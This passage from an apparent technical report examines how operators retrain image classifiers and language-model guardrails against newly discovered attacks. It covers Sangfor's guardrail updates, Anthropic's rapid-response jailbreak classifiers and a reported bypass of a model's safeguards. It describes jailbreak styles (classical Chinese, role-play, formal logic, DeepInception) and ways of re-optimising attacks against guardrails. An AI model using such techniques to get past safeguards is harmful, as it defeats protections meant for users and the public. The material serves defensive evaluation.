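The classifier forgets less if the defender also trains it on the older attacks. This is called replay, though a replay test involves no training. Dai and colleagues tried two versions. Worst-case fine-tuning runs every known attack on each image and trains on the most harmful result. Sampled fine-tuning, adapted from Croce and Hein's 2022 method, uses one attack per batch of images, and the probability of picking an attack is proportional to the model's current loss under it. If StAdv and the $\ell_2$ attack are the only two options and the loss is twice as high under StAdv, it picks StAdv two-thirds of the time.

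### A penalty on how far an attack moves the scores

Dai and colleagues' own contribution is a penalty that they add to the training objective, both in the initial training and in fine-tuning. A classifier produces a raw score for each category, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation penalises the model according to how far an attack can move these scores:

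$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\overline{s_C}, \quad \text{where} \quad s_C(x)=\max_{z\in C(x)}\lVert h(z)-h(x)\rVert_2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of scores for image $x$, $C(x)$ is the set of images the attack can make from it, and $s_C(x)$ is the furthest the attack can move the scores. The bar denotes the average over the training images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an attack changes the scores for "cat" and "dog" from 5 and 1 to 3 and 2. The label is still "cat", but the scores have moved by $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\approx 2.2$, which the training penalizes.

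A bound on the difference between two attacks motivates the penalty. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be one model's losses under two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the changes each attack allows. For $n$ randomly drawn images, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le M_1\big(\overline{s_{C_1}}+\overline{s_{C_2}}\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}},$$

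where the bars now denote averages over the $n$ images.

In the proof, $M_1$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the scores change, so two attacked versions of an image can differ in loss by at most $M_1$ times the distance between their scores. By the triangle inequality, that distance is no greater than the sum of the distances from each version's scores to the original image's scores. The last term accounts for sampling error. If the largest possible loss $M_2$ is 1, this term is about 0.014 for 10,000 images and $\rho=0.05$.

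If training keeps both distances small, the model can't do much worse under one attack than under the other. But the defender can calculate the penalty only for known attacks, and the bound doesn't guarantee a small distance for an undiscovered one. The bound also requires a loss that has a maximum and changes gradually with the scores. The usual training loss has no maximum, and a count of wrong labels doesn't change gradually because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a label becomes wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the penalty works.

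The table shows results for sampled fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty. All figures are percentages, and the attacks are listed in the order they arrive.

| New attack | Penalty | Accuracy under it before fine-tuning | Accuracy under it afterwards | Union accuracy over known attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | No | 2.08 | 54.27 | 48.13 |
| StAdv | Yes | 48.23 | 65.14 | 55.83 |
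| $\ell_\infty$ | No | 14.38 | 33.38 | 28.96 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Yes | 15.36 | 36.59 | 35.68 |
| ReColor | No | 62.52 | 68.05 | 29.44 |
| ReColor | Yes | 72.16 | 72.35 | 34.92 |

The penalty raised the final union accuracy by 5.48 points. Its largest effect came earlier, when the model had trained only on the $\ell_2$ attack. At that stage it raised accuracy under StAdv, which the model had not yet seen, from 2.08% to 48.23%. An operator would need a gain like this to stay within the looser limit on the day it discovers an attack. But the gain depends heavily on $\lambda$. In a separate run at half the strength, accuracy under StAdv was only 17.44%.

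The ReColor results also show why the operator should test before retraining. With the penalty, the model scored 72.16% under ReColor before fine-tuning and 72.35% afterwards, while union accuracy over all four attacks went from 35.52% to 34.92%. Dai and colleagues spent 3.35 hours on this update without any measurable gain.

The figures for StAdv and ReColor are probably less reliable than the others. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks but only 20 optimisation steps for the other two, and a longer search might have found more errors.

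### Other datasets and a different order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on the other datasets and with a second sequence of attacks ($\ell_\infty$, StAdv, ReColor, then $\ell_2$). The table gives the final union accuracy over all four attacks, in per cent. The last column is for models trained from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image.

| Dataset and first attack | Sampled | Sampled, with penalty | Worst-case | From scratch |
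|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_2$ | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |

The penalty helped in five of the six cases, by 0.1 to 6.3 points, and did harm in the other. On every dataset, switching to the sequence that starts with the $\ell_\infty$ attack made a bigger difference than the penalty did. The later attacks also came in a different order, so the first attack may not explain the whole difference.

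Worst-case fine-tuning without the penalty beat sampled fine-tuning with it in every case but one, but it is slower because it runs every known attack on every image. The last update on CIFAR-10, in the sequence that starts with the $\ell_2$ attack, took 8.45 hours, compared with 3.35 for sampled fine-tuning with the penalty and about 61 for training from scratch. All three would fit easily into a 14-day grace period, so an operator with that long should choose by union accuracy, not speed. Speed would matter for a much larger model, or if the operator had to fix the vulnerability the same day.

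To test how much the results depend on the choice of attacks, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette models on 144 pairs, combining 12 first attacks with 12 new ones. Using the penalty during fine-tuning raised union accuracy for most pairs, by up to 8.66 points, but usually lowered clean accuracy. They also tried a penalty that needs less compute, which measures how random noise changes the scores. It helped in initial training but did harm in fine-tuning.

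None of this brings an image classifier near the 5% limit of the running example. The highest union accuracy in the table is 55.31%, so an attacker who knows the model and can choose among four attacks still defeats it on almost 45% of images. In a comparison of ten CIFAR-10 models, each trained on one attack, the highest union accuracy over all 12 attack types was 8.36%. An operator with a strict limit would need filters, human review or access restrictions as well as retraining.

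### Adapting from ten examples per category

The methods described so far all need the attack's program, which can produce as many training images as the defender wants. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender receives only ten labelled attack images per category for each new attack. That is 100 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

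Their system leaves the production model unchanged. A second network learns to classify attacked images, and a small third network estimates how much weight to give each of the other two for each input. When examples of a new attack arrive, the system first classifies them and discards those it gets right. It then gives the second network a new set of outputs for that attack. With ten categories, for example, output 3 might stand for a cat altered by the initial attack and output 23 for a cat altered by the second new attack. The system divides the output number by ten and keeps the remainder, so it reports both as "cat".

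Training runs for four passes and adjusts only the new outputs, not the layers that extract features from the image. To limit forgetting without storing old images, the system keeps the average feature values for each category under each earlier attack and trains on these averages alongside the new examples. The initial training also reserves room for future outputs, because the network could otherwise overfit to the ten examples per category, memorising them instead of learning the general pattern.

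On ImageNet-100, nine attacks reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to almost zero. With the defence, accuracy was between 81.9% and 83.7% under each attack, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 89.8% to 88.1%. But all nine attacks limit how much any one pixel can change, and they differ mainly in how they search for a harmful change. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used attacks with four kinds of limit. Average accuracy over the attacks encountered so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after eight new ones. A version with many examples and a separate defence network for each attack still averaged 95.2%.

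These percentages are averages, so union accuracy may be lower. They also can't be compared with Dai and colleagues' figures, because the attacker here knows the production model's design and training data but not the defence, and optimises each image against the unprotected model alone. An attacker who knew about the defence could also try to make the weighting network treat altered images as clean and rely mostly on the unprotected model. In the engine experiment described earlier, re-optimising against the defended model made the attack far more successful.

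Wang and colleagues suggest that the system might eventually need no further updates. After it adapted to 30 simulated attacks, its average accuracy under four attacks it had never trained on levelled off at about 89%. But all four, like the initial attack, limit how much any one pixel can change, so this is little evidence about how the system would handle a new type of attack such as StAdv.

The step that discards correctly classified examples is useful in any retraining process. If the model already classifies every captured example correctly, it has nothing to learn from the sample. But this step only tests the model on replayed examples, and the same attack might still succeed if the attacker re-optimises it.

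### Retraining when the old attack inputs are gone

An operator may have had to delete old attack inputs for legal or privacy reasons. In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) measured how much robustness a model loses when it is later trained without them, and how much of that robustness a method called AIR can preserve. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack learned first, after the model has also learned the second task. The last column shows results for a model trained on both tasks together.

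| Learned first, then second | Ordinary retraining | AIR | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14 | 43.00 | 42.56 |
| FGSM, then PGD | 34.90 | 53.39 | 49.81 |
| PGD, then clean images | 15.19 | 41.21 | 44.86 |
| Strong PGD, then weak PGD | 10.89 | 29.09 | 36.57 |

In the same experiments, a model that had just been trained on PGD was about 45% accurate under that attack. Retraining it on clean images alone cut that to 15.19%, while its accuracy on clean images was 83.59%. A routine update can therefore undo much of an earlier defence while the usual metrics still look normal. The operator should repeat its tests of old attacks after every retraining, even one that only adds ordinary data.

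In the last row, accuracy under the strong attack fell to 10.89% as the model learned about the weak one. This is surprising because the strong attack could change each pixel ten times as much, and one might expect a model that resists large changes to keep resisting them while it learns about small ones.

AIR keeps a copy of the old model. It takes images made with the new attack, distorts them with noise, rotation and cropping, and blends them in pairs. While the new model learns the new attack, AIR trains it to give the same outputs as the old model on these distorted and blended images. This preserves much of what the old model had learned without using any of the old data. In the first row, AIR has lower accuracy under the newer attack than ordinary retraining, 52.26% compared with 60.24%. The benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where AIR raised accuracy under PGD in the same sequence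 only from 20.89% to 23.40%.

FGSM and PGD search for changes within the same limit, so the attacks in these sequences differ in how well they search and are not new types of attack. Zhou and Hua also didn't check the results with AutoAttack. Dai and colleagues point out that a defender who knows how an old attack works can always generate new examples of it. An operator should therefore keep the programs it used to reconstruct earlier attacks, even if it has to delete the captured inputs.

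### What an operator with captured examples can do

Adversarial training needs fresh attack images for every batch, but an operator with 300 captured uploads has a fixed set. A model trained on that set can learn to recognise those files without learning to resist the attack that produced them. The 2024 paper distinguishes continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns how the attack works, from adversarial resilience, in which the defender has only the altered inputs it has seen. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' training method addresses the first, easier case. They acknowledge that recovering from an adversary's own unpublished attack would also require a system that detects the attack and produces new examples of it.

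Wang and colleagues study a situation closer to the operator's, but they made their few examples by running known attacks on correctly labeled training images. The inputs an operator captures don't come with reliable labels, and ten examples of a category might all be copies of one template.

The two definitions also start the grace period at different times. In continual adaptive robustness, it starts when the defender discovers the attack. In adversarial resilience, it starts when the attack becomes available to the attacker. If the attackers in the running example had begun four weeks before 2 March, an operator that recovered on 16 March would have met its 14-day limit, although the attackers had had six weeks. The operator should record both dates where the logs allow it, because recovery time measured from discovery leaves out any delay in detecting the attack.

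The grace period also has to cover labeling the captured files, reconstructing the attack method and testing the new version. If labeling and reconstruction take eight days and testing takes two, only four of the 14 days remain for retraining. An update took hours in Dai and colleagues' experiments, so reconstructing the method may well take an operator longer than retraining.

If the team can't reconstruct the attack method in time, it can still train on the captured files, but it should hold out some templates for testing, perhaps three out of ten. If the model withstands the attack on those three, that would suggest it has learned more than the individual files, but three templates are far too few to establish that the attack's success rate is below 5%.

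## Sangfor's guardrail and its numerical bars for release

An operator with only a few dozen captured examples of an attack can have language models write the rest of the training data. Sangfor, a Chinese cybersecurity company, has used this method since April 2026 to update a guardrail it runs in production. The guardrail is a classifier that checks the requests to a language model and the model's replies, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It is itself a small language model with 1.7 billion weights. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The original version, $v_0$, went into service on 30 March 2026, and the paper reports results for six updates, $v_1$ to $v_6$.

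### From 30 examples to a new version

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guardrail fails on a new threat. Three of the six published threats are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a language model will answer it. These used classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three are false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. They look like ordinary text, and the guardrail had never learned to treat their subjects as harmful.

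Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. New subjects are harder to notice because the wording doesn't look like an attack, and staff discover most of them when a customer complains. Sangfor also searches for new subjects automatically. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. The system keeps conversations that are further from their neighbours than 99% of the training examples are, and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 members, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm.

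Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains a guardrail when a detector flags unusual inputs. The detector never flagged the territorial claims or the dangerous advice, so AdaptiveGuard was not retrained on either.

For each confirmed threat, staff write a description and attach at least 30 examples. The description of gambling, for example, covers advice on how to bet or cheat but excludes research on gambling and warnings against it. Language models then write about 4,000 records, half of them harmful. For a jailbreak, they infer the rules of the disguise from the examples and apply them to requests from a labelled stock of over 100,000. For a new subject, they imitate the examples and also write harmless requests on the same subject. Without the harmless half, the guardrail could learn to block everything in classical Chinese, or every mention of gambling.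 Automated checks return malformed or mislabelled records for repair.

The production model then judges each remaining record eight times. It chooses each verdict at random, with the probability it assigns to that verdict, so an uncertain model will sometimes contradict itself. If $e$ is the number of wrong verdicts and $\bar p$ the model's average confidence, the record counts as hard when

$$e \ge 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \bar p \le 0.8.$$

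A model that gets a record wrong one time in ten has a 57% chance ($1-0.9^8$) of at least one wrong verdict in eight. The confidence condition adds records that the model happened to get right every time, but with low confidence.

The system keeps every hard record. For each label, it adds easy records equal to 25% or 50% of the number of hard ones, using the higher rate for the label the model already handles better. In the role-play round, the published totals imply about 1,100 harmless and 570 harmful hard records. Adding the easy records brought the total to 2,235. When Ming and colleagues trained the new version on the hard records alone, most of the training examples were requests it should allow, and it caught only 89.37% of role-play attacks. With the easy records included, it caught 97.70%. Training on all 4,000 records gave nearly the same result on role-play and a slightly worse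 one on gambling, so the selection mainly saves computation.

Each new version starts from the same general-purpose base model and trains on the original data plus the records kept from every round so far. Training on all the earlier threats again should limit the forgetting seen in image classifiers.

By the time training starts, Sangfor has in effect tested the production model on several thousand fresh examples. It uses the results to choose training records. Sangfor could also use them to decide whether to retrain at all, but Ming and colleagues describe no point at which a good result would end the round.

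### The release rule

After training, the system chooses the next step from the new version's F1 scores. F1, which some of the malware results also used, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked inputs that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful inputs that the guardrail blocks), so it lies closer to the lower of the two. If $TP$ is the number of harmful inputs blocked, $FP$ the number of harmless inputs blocked and $FN$ the number of harmful inputs missed, then

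$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Ming and colleagues multiply the result by 100. Let $F_1^{\text{new}}$ be the score on the new threat, and $\Delta^{\text{prior}}$ the largest fall on any earlier threat compared with the version in service. The rule is

$$\text{next step} = \begin{cases} \text{generate new data} & \text{if } F_1^{\text{new}} < 90, \\ \text{release} & \text{if } F_1^{\text{new}} \ge 95 \text{ and } \Delta^{\text{prior}} \le 5, \\ \text{further training} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

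A version that scores 97 on the new threat but has lost six points on an old one therefore goes to further training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt eight times, and training rewards correct verdicts and penalises missed attacks more heavily than false blocks. The system then checks the version against the same bars. If it still fails, the round goes back for new data, and after a second failure staff take over.

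Two of the six rounds needed this stage. In the classical-Chinese round, the first attempt scored 92.65, which was too high to call for new data but too low for release. Further training raised the score to 96.65. Since this was the first round, there were no earlier threats to check. In the role-play round, the score rose from 93.46 to 98.44. Before the repair, the largest fall on an earlier threat was about two points, so only the score on the new threat prevented release.

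An F1 of 95 permits more errors than it may seem to. The role-play test contains 1,260 harmful inputs and 643 harmless ones. A model that never blocked a harmless input could miss 120 attacks (9.5%, nearly twice the limit in the running example) and still qualify for release. A model that caught every attack could block 132 harmless inputs, about one in five, and still qualify.

### Was retraining needed?

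Ming and colleagues published separate error rates for the gambling and role-play threats. All figures in the table are percentages, except F1, which is on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Threat | Version | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Original ($v_0$) | 42.58 | 17.79 | 52.42 |
| Gambling | Released ($v_4$) | 98.88 | 1.50 | 98.61 |
| Role-play | Original ($v_0$) | 97.38 | 66.87 | 84.12 |
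| Role-play | Released ($v_5$) | 97.70 | 1.71 | 98.44 |

The original model failed the release bar on both threats. It let through 57% of the harmful gambling requests, which would fail any sensible bar. On role-play, it failed because it blocked 430 of the 643 harmless requests. It let through only 33 of the 1,260 role-play attacks (2.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 3.7% if the inputs are independent), which would meet a 5% limit on attack success.

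Retraining on role-play caught four more attacks and stopped 419 false blocks. It may well have been worthwhile, since customers are annoyed by a guardrail that refuses most harmless role-play. But the robustness verdict on this test was not a reason to retrain. Raising the threshold for blocking might have removed some of the false blocks with less effort, though the guardrail would then have missed more attacks. Ming and colleagues do not report trying it.

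These rates describe $v_0$, which was no longer in service when the two rounds began. The gambling round started from $v_3$, which had an F1 score of 59.97 on that test. If it blocked as many harmless requests as $v_0$, it still caught only about half the harmful ones. The role-play round started from $v_4$, which scored 87.33. A model could get that score by catching 78% of attacks and blocking no harmless requests, or by catching every attack and blocking 57% of harmless requests. An F1 score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the production model withstood the attack.

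F1 has this weakness because it leaves out the harmless inputs that a classifier correctly lets through. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that their number "can change arbitrarily without changing F-measure". A guardrail that blocked every input would score 79.7 on the role-play test, only four or five points below $v_0$. On the gambling test it would score 64.2, well above both $v_0$ and $v_3$.

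F1 also depends on the share of harmful inputs in the test. If harmless role-play requests outnumbered attacks by ten to one, the original model's F1 would drop from 84 to about 22, even with the same catch and false-block rates. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for evaluating AI in medical imaging, advises checking that positive cases are as common in a study as in the population where people will use the system. Between 45% and 70% of the inputs in Sangfor's tests are harmful, and the share in live traffic is almost certainly far lower.

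*F* (2020) argues that F1's practice of ignoring correctly passed cases can be appropriate in fraud detection, where there may be a huge number of legitimate transactions that nobody needs to examine. The same might be said of a guardrail's ordinary traffic. F1 does count false blocks, but relative to the number of attacks in the test, whereas a customer cares what share of its ordinary requests the guardrail refuses.

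Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a different single number, balanced accuracy, for classifiers that judge language models' answers. It is the average of the share of harmful inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs allowed, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful inputs. But the original guardrail scores 62.4% on gambling and 65.3% on role-play, which makes two opposite failures look almost the same. They want one number because they need to rank classifiers, but a release decision doesn't require a ranking, so the operator can set a separate bar for each kind of error.

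China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, it requires a service to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of legitimate ones, with 300 of each sampled for the test. The standard covers complete services, but its two bars would also work for a guardrail. In Sangfor's tests, the original model fails both bars on gambling. On role-play it passes the first but fails the second, so the team needs a repair that reduces refusals of legitimate questions. The released versions pass both bars on both threats.

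### Tests built from published attacks

Sangfor built the six main tests from its own traffic. Ming and colleagues describe them as harmful inputs the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, with some harmless cases written by staff. That description must be incomplete, because $v_0$ caught nearly all the attacks in the role-play test. If the tests do contain unusually many of the guardrail's past mistakes, the 66.87% false-block rate overstates how often it blocked harmless role-play in general. The tests exclude the examples staff supplied at the start of each round, so the new versions did not simply memorise the answers.

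As a check, Ming and colleagues added three sets of jailbreaks from outside research. They ran a published search method to produce 500 attacks in classical Chinese, took 529 role-play attacks from the DeepInception project, and reproduced a method that expresses requests in formal logic to make another 500. These sets contain no harmless inputs. F1 is therefore higher than the share of attacks caught, $c$, whenever some attacks get through:

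$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

The published score of 92.36 on the logic attacks means the guardrail caught about 86% of them. The table converts the other scores the same way.

| Reproduced attack | Caught by $v_0$ | Caught by $v_6$ | F1 of $v_6$ | Attack success rate against $v_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% | 94.03 | 11% |
| Role-play (DeepInception) | 70% | 94% | 97.08 | 6% |
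| Formal logic | 56% | 86% | 92.36 | 14% |

The improvement is large, and the guardrail had not trained on these attacks, so it evidently learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's traffic. But the observed attack success rate is above 5% on all three sets, and two of the F1 scores are below 95, although the release rule doesn't apply to these sets.

The DeepInception result also makes the case for retraining on role-play attacks much stronger. The original model caught 97% of the role-play attacks in Sangfor's test but only 70% of the DeepInception attacks. Of the DeepInception attacks, $v_4$, the version in service before the role-play round, caught about 80%, and the released $v_5$ caught 96%. An operator who knew only the 97% result would have concluded that the guardrail withstood role-play attacks and had a false-block problem.

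Some public guardrails did about as well on two of these sets without any retraining by Sangfor. Qwen3Guard's smallest version caught about 96% of the DeepInception attacks, and its largest caught 84% of the logic attacks. But Sangfor could not have solved the problem by switching to either, because neither scored above 87 on Sangfor's own tests for role-play and mathematical notation, which include harmless inputs. The DeepInception and logic sets don't measure false blocks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would get a perfect score on them.

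None of the published tests is a re-optimised attack. The appendix describes the search that produced the classical-Chinese set, but not a repeat of that search against each version of the guardrail. Every version received the same fixed inputs, so the reproduced sets amount to variant tests. Re-optimising an attack against a guardrail is feasible. *DARWIN Guard* describes an attack program that keeps changing and combining jailbreak strategies to expose weaknesses in the current version of a guardrail. Ming and colleagues also did not test union accuracy, for instance by putting the same request into classical Chinese, role-play and equations.

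### Small losses over many rounds

The release rule compares each new version only with the one before it. The score on a threat could therefore start at 96.65, drop five points in each of the next five rounds and end at 71.65 without breaking the limit on how far a score may fall. The table shows how F1 changed on Sangfor's tests once each threat had entered the training data.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
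|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 96.65 | | | | | |
| $v_2$ | 96.11 | 98.98 | | | | |
| $v_3$ | 95.56 | 98.85 | 99.21 | | | |
| $v_4$ | 95.23 | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 | | |
| $v_5$ | 96.41 | 98.99 | 99.21 | 99.03 | 98.44 | |
| $v_6$ | 96.24 | 99.12 | 99.22 | 98.20 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

The cumulative losses stayed small. The largest fall in one round was 0.83 points, on gambling in the last update, and no threat ended more than 0.57 points below its score at release. Only classical Chinese declined for several rounds in a row. It lost 1.42 points between $v_1$ and $v_4$, and the first attempt at $v_5$ scored only 93.76 on it. That attempt needed an extra training stage anyway because of its role-play score, and this stage brought classical Chinese back up to 96.41. The decline may have been chance variation between training runs, since $v_6$ scored 96.24 without the extra stage.

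Results on the reproduced attacks changed more. The share of the 500 classical-Chinese attacks that succeeded rose from about 5% against $v_3$ to 10% against $v_4$ and 13% against $v_5$. Over the same three versions, F1 on Sangfor's own classical-Chinese test rose slightly overall. F1 on the reproduced set fell twice, but neither fall exceeded five points, so the rule would have allowed both even if it had covered that set. F1 on that set had risen by more than five points between $v_2$ and $v_3$, so part of the later fall may reflect an unusually good result for $v_3$.

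The rule also doesn't cover general screening, which Ming and colleagues tracked separately on six public benchmarks. On each, the final model scored above the original or within a quarter of a point of it. The score on one benchmark, from OpenAI, fell four points in the gambling round but recovered in the next.

The five-point allowance is generous for small tests. The test for dangerous advice has only 128 harmful inputs, so a fall from 99.61 to just within the limit could mean a dozen more missed attacks, nearly a tenth of those inputs. A safer rule would keep the limit on how far a score can fall in each round and add a minimum score for every earlier threat. A minimum of 95 would not have blocked any version released in the table's six rounds.

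### Speed, and the attack that Sangfor's system could not fix

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had 15 new threats to add. The automated system produced a releasable version for 14 of them, including the six described here. The staff had previously managed three or four a month.

A typical round took about 16 hours. Staff spent two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, and the system spent about five generating data, three checking and selecting it, and six training the model on eight high-end graphics processors. The two rounds with further training took about 24 hours. By hand, the same work took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues estimate that the system saves roughly four-fifths of the time. That is near the top of the range these figures allow, which runs from 40% (24 hours instead of 40) to 82% (16 instead of 90). The times are counted from when staff take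 up the threat, so they exclude the period when the attack went undetected. They apparently also exclude the release review, which Ming and colleagues name as one of the things that now limit the speed of the process.

The results don't depend on one base model. Ming and colleagues repeated the six rounds with three others, of up to eight billion weights, and every final version scored above 95 on all six of Sangfor's tests. But Sangfor defined the threats, chose which six to report and built the main tests, and two of the paper's eight authors work there. The company has published all nine test sets, so outsiders can at least examine the labels and run other guardrails on the same tests. There are no published scores for the other eight threats that the system closed, and no figures on how many attacks got through after any release.

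The one failure was on an attack written in a language with little training data. After two failed rounds, Sangfor's staff took over the case. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the language models that generate the training records, which produce poor examples because they are weak in such languages. Better selection or longer training can't do much about that. An operator who relies on generated data should expect the same problem wherever the attacker has knowledge that the generating models lack.

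Sangfor also chose to keep human confirmation, partly to make it harder for an attacker to feed bad examples into the training data. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so neither the training data nor the release tests cover jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

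## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and updates from a few examples

Sangfor's practice of training on generated variants of a few captured attacks follows earlier research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences against jailbreaks within hours of release. They proposed that operators watch for new jailbreaks and update the guardrail quickly, instead of relying on a fixed defence to stop every attack.

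### One captured example of each jailbreak

Like Sangfor's system, Peng and colleagues' method uses a language model to work out the trick behind a captured jailbreak and apply it to other harmful requests. They tried to generate 1,000 variants for each type of jailbreak and compared five ways of using them. Fine-tuning the guardrail on the variants and on harmless requests worked best. The other four did not change the guardrail's weights. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to filter out similar requests.

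They tested six types of jailbreak on three language models, all behind the same guardrail. For each type, the update included one form of the attack but left out a variant. In one case, the update included requests in a simple cipher or in number codes, and the omitted variant used Morse code.

After an update from one example of each type, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on the seen forms and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. If a variant had succeeded on 60% of attempts, a 15-fold reduction would leave 4%, just under the 5% limit in the running example. But both factors are averages over models and types of jailbreak, so a particular type could still be well above the limit. The text patterns also cut success on the seen forms more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the unseen variants.

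Most of the improvement came from generating more examples. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guardrail on repeated copies of the captured jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across seen and unseen forms of the jailbreaks. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each jailbreak type, the rate was about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to generate the variants helped less, with the rate roughly 40% lower for the strongest model than for the weakest.

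After fine-tuning, the guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its original level. They also took the harmless requests for training and measurement from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they acknowledge that the guardrail may have partly adapted to it. The increase is likely to be larger on requests unlike those in the training data.

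Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance to imitate attackers who adapt, so their experiment tests variants rather than a re-optimised attack.

### When a temporary weakness is tolerable

A system that relies on quick updates will sometimes be vulnerable. Peng and colleagues think this is acceptable if each failure does little harm, but not if a single reply can cause great damage.

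Anthropic uses the method to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the method is suitable there because an attacker without expertise would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. Anthropic is mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. It expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

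The argument depends on the attacker needing prolonged help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

### How Anthropic finds a jailbreak and updates the classifier

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company learns of new jailbreaks. Slower, more accurate classifiers re-examine past conversations. A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets. Staff sort the findings by severity and aim to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks.

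How Anthropic responds also depends on how widely the jailbreak is known, how useful its answers are, how much work a repair needs and how the repair would affect legitimate users. Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier in one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a basic weakness may require a new kind of defence, which may take weeks or months.

Anthropic tested its update method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had asked to attack an earlier system. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of those in the first half, and trained a classifier on the variants. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date imitates real use better than a random split would, because an operator can only train on attacks that have already happened. But the attackers wrote the later prompts before the updated classifier existed, so they could not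 adapt to it.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects training on more examples of harmless biology would reduce this rate.

### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

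According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company checked the finding by giving other models the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which the classifier had blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI systems, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

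The 99% figure is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials or say whether anyone re-optimised the technique against the new classifier.

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The grade combines scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
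- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

The combined score sets a minimum grade, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at level 0. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak lets a model discover Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

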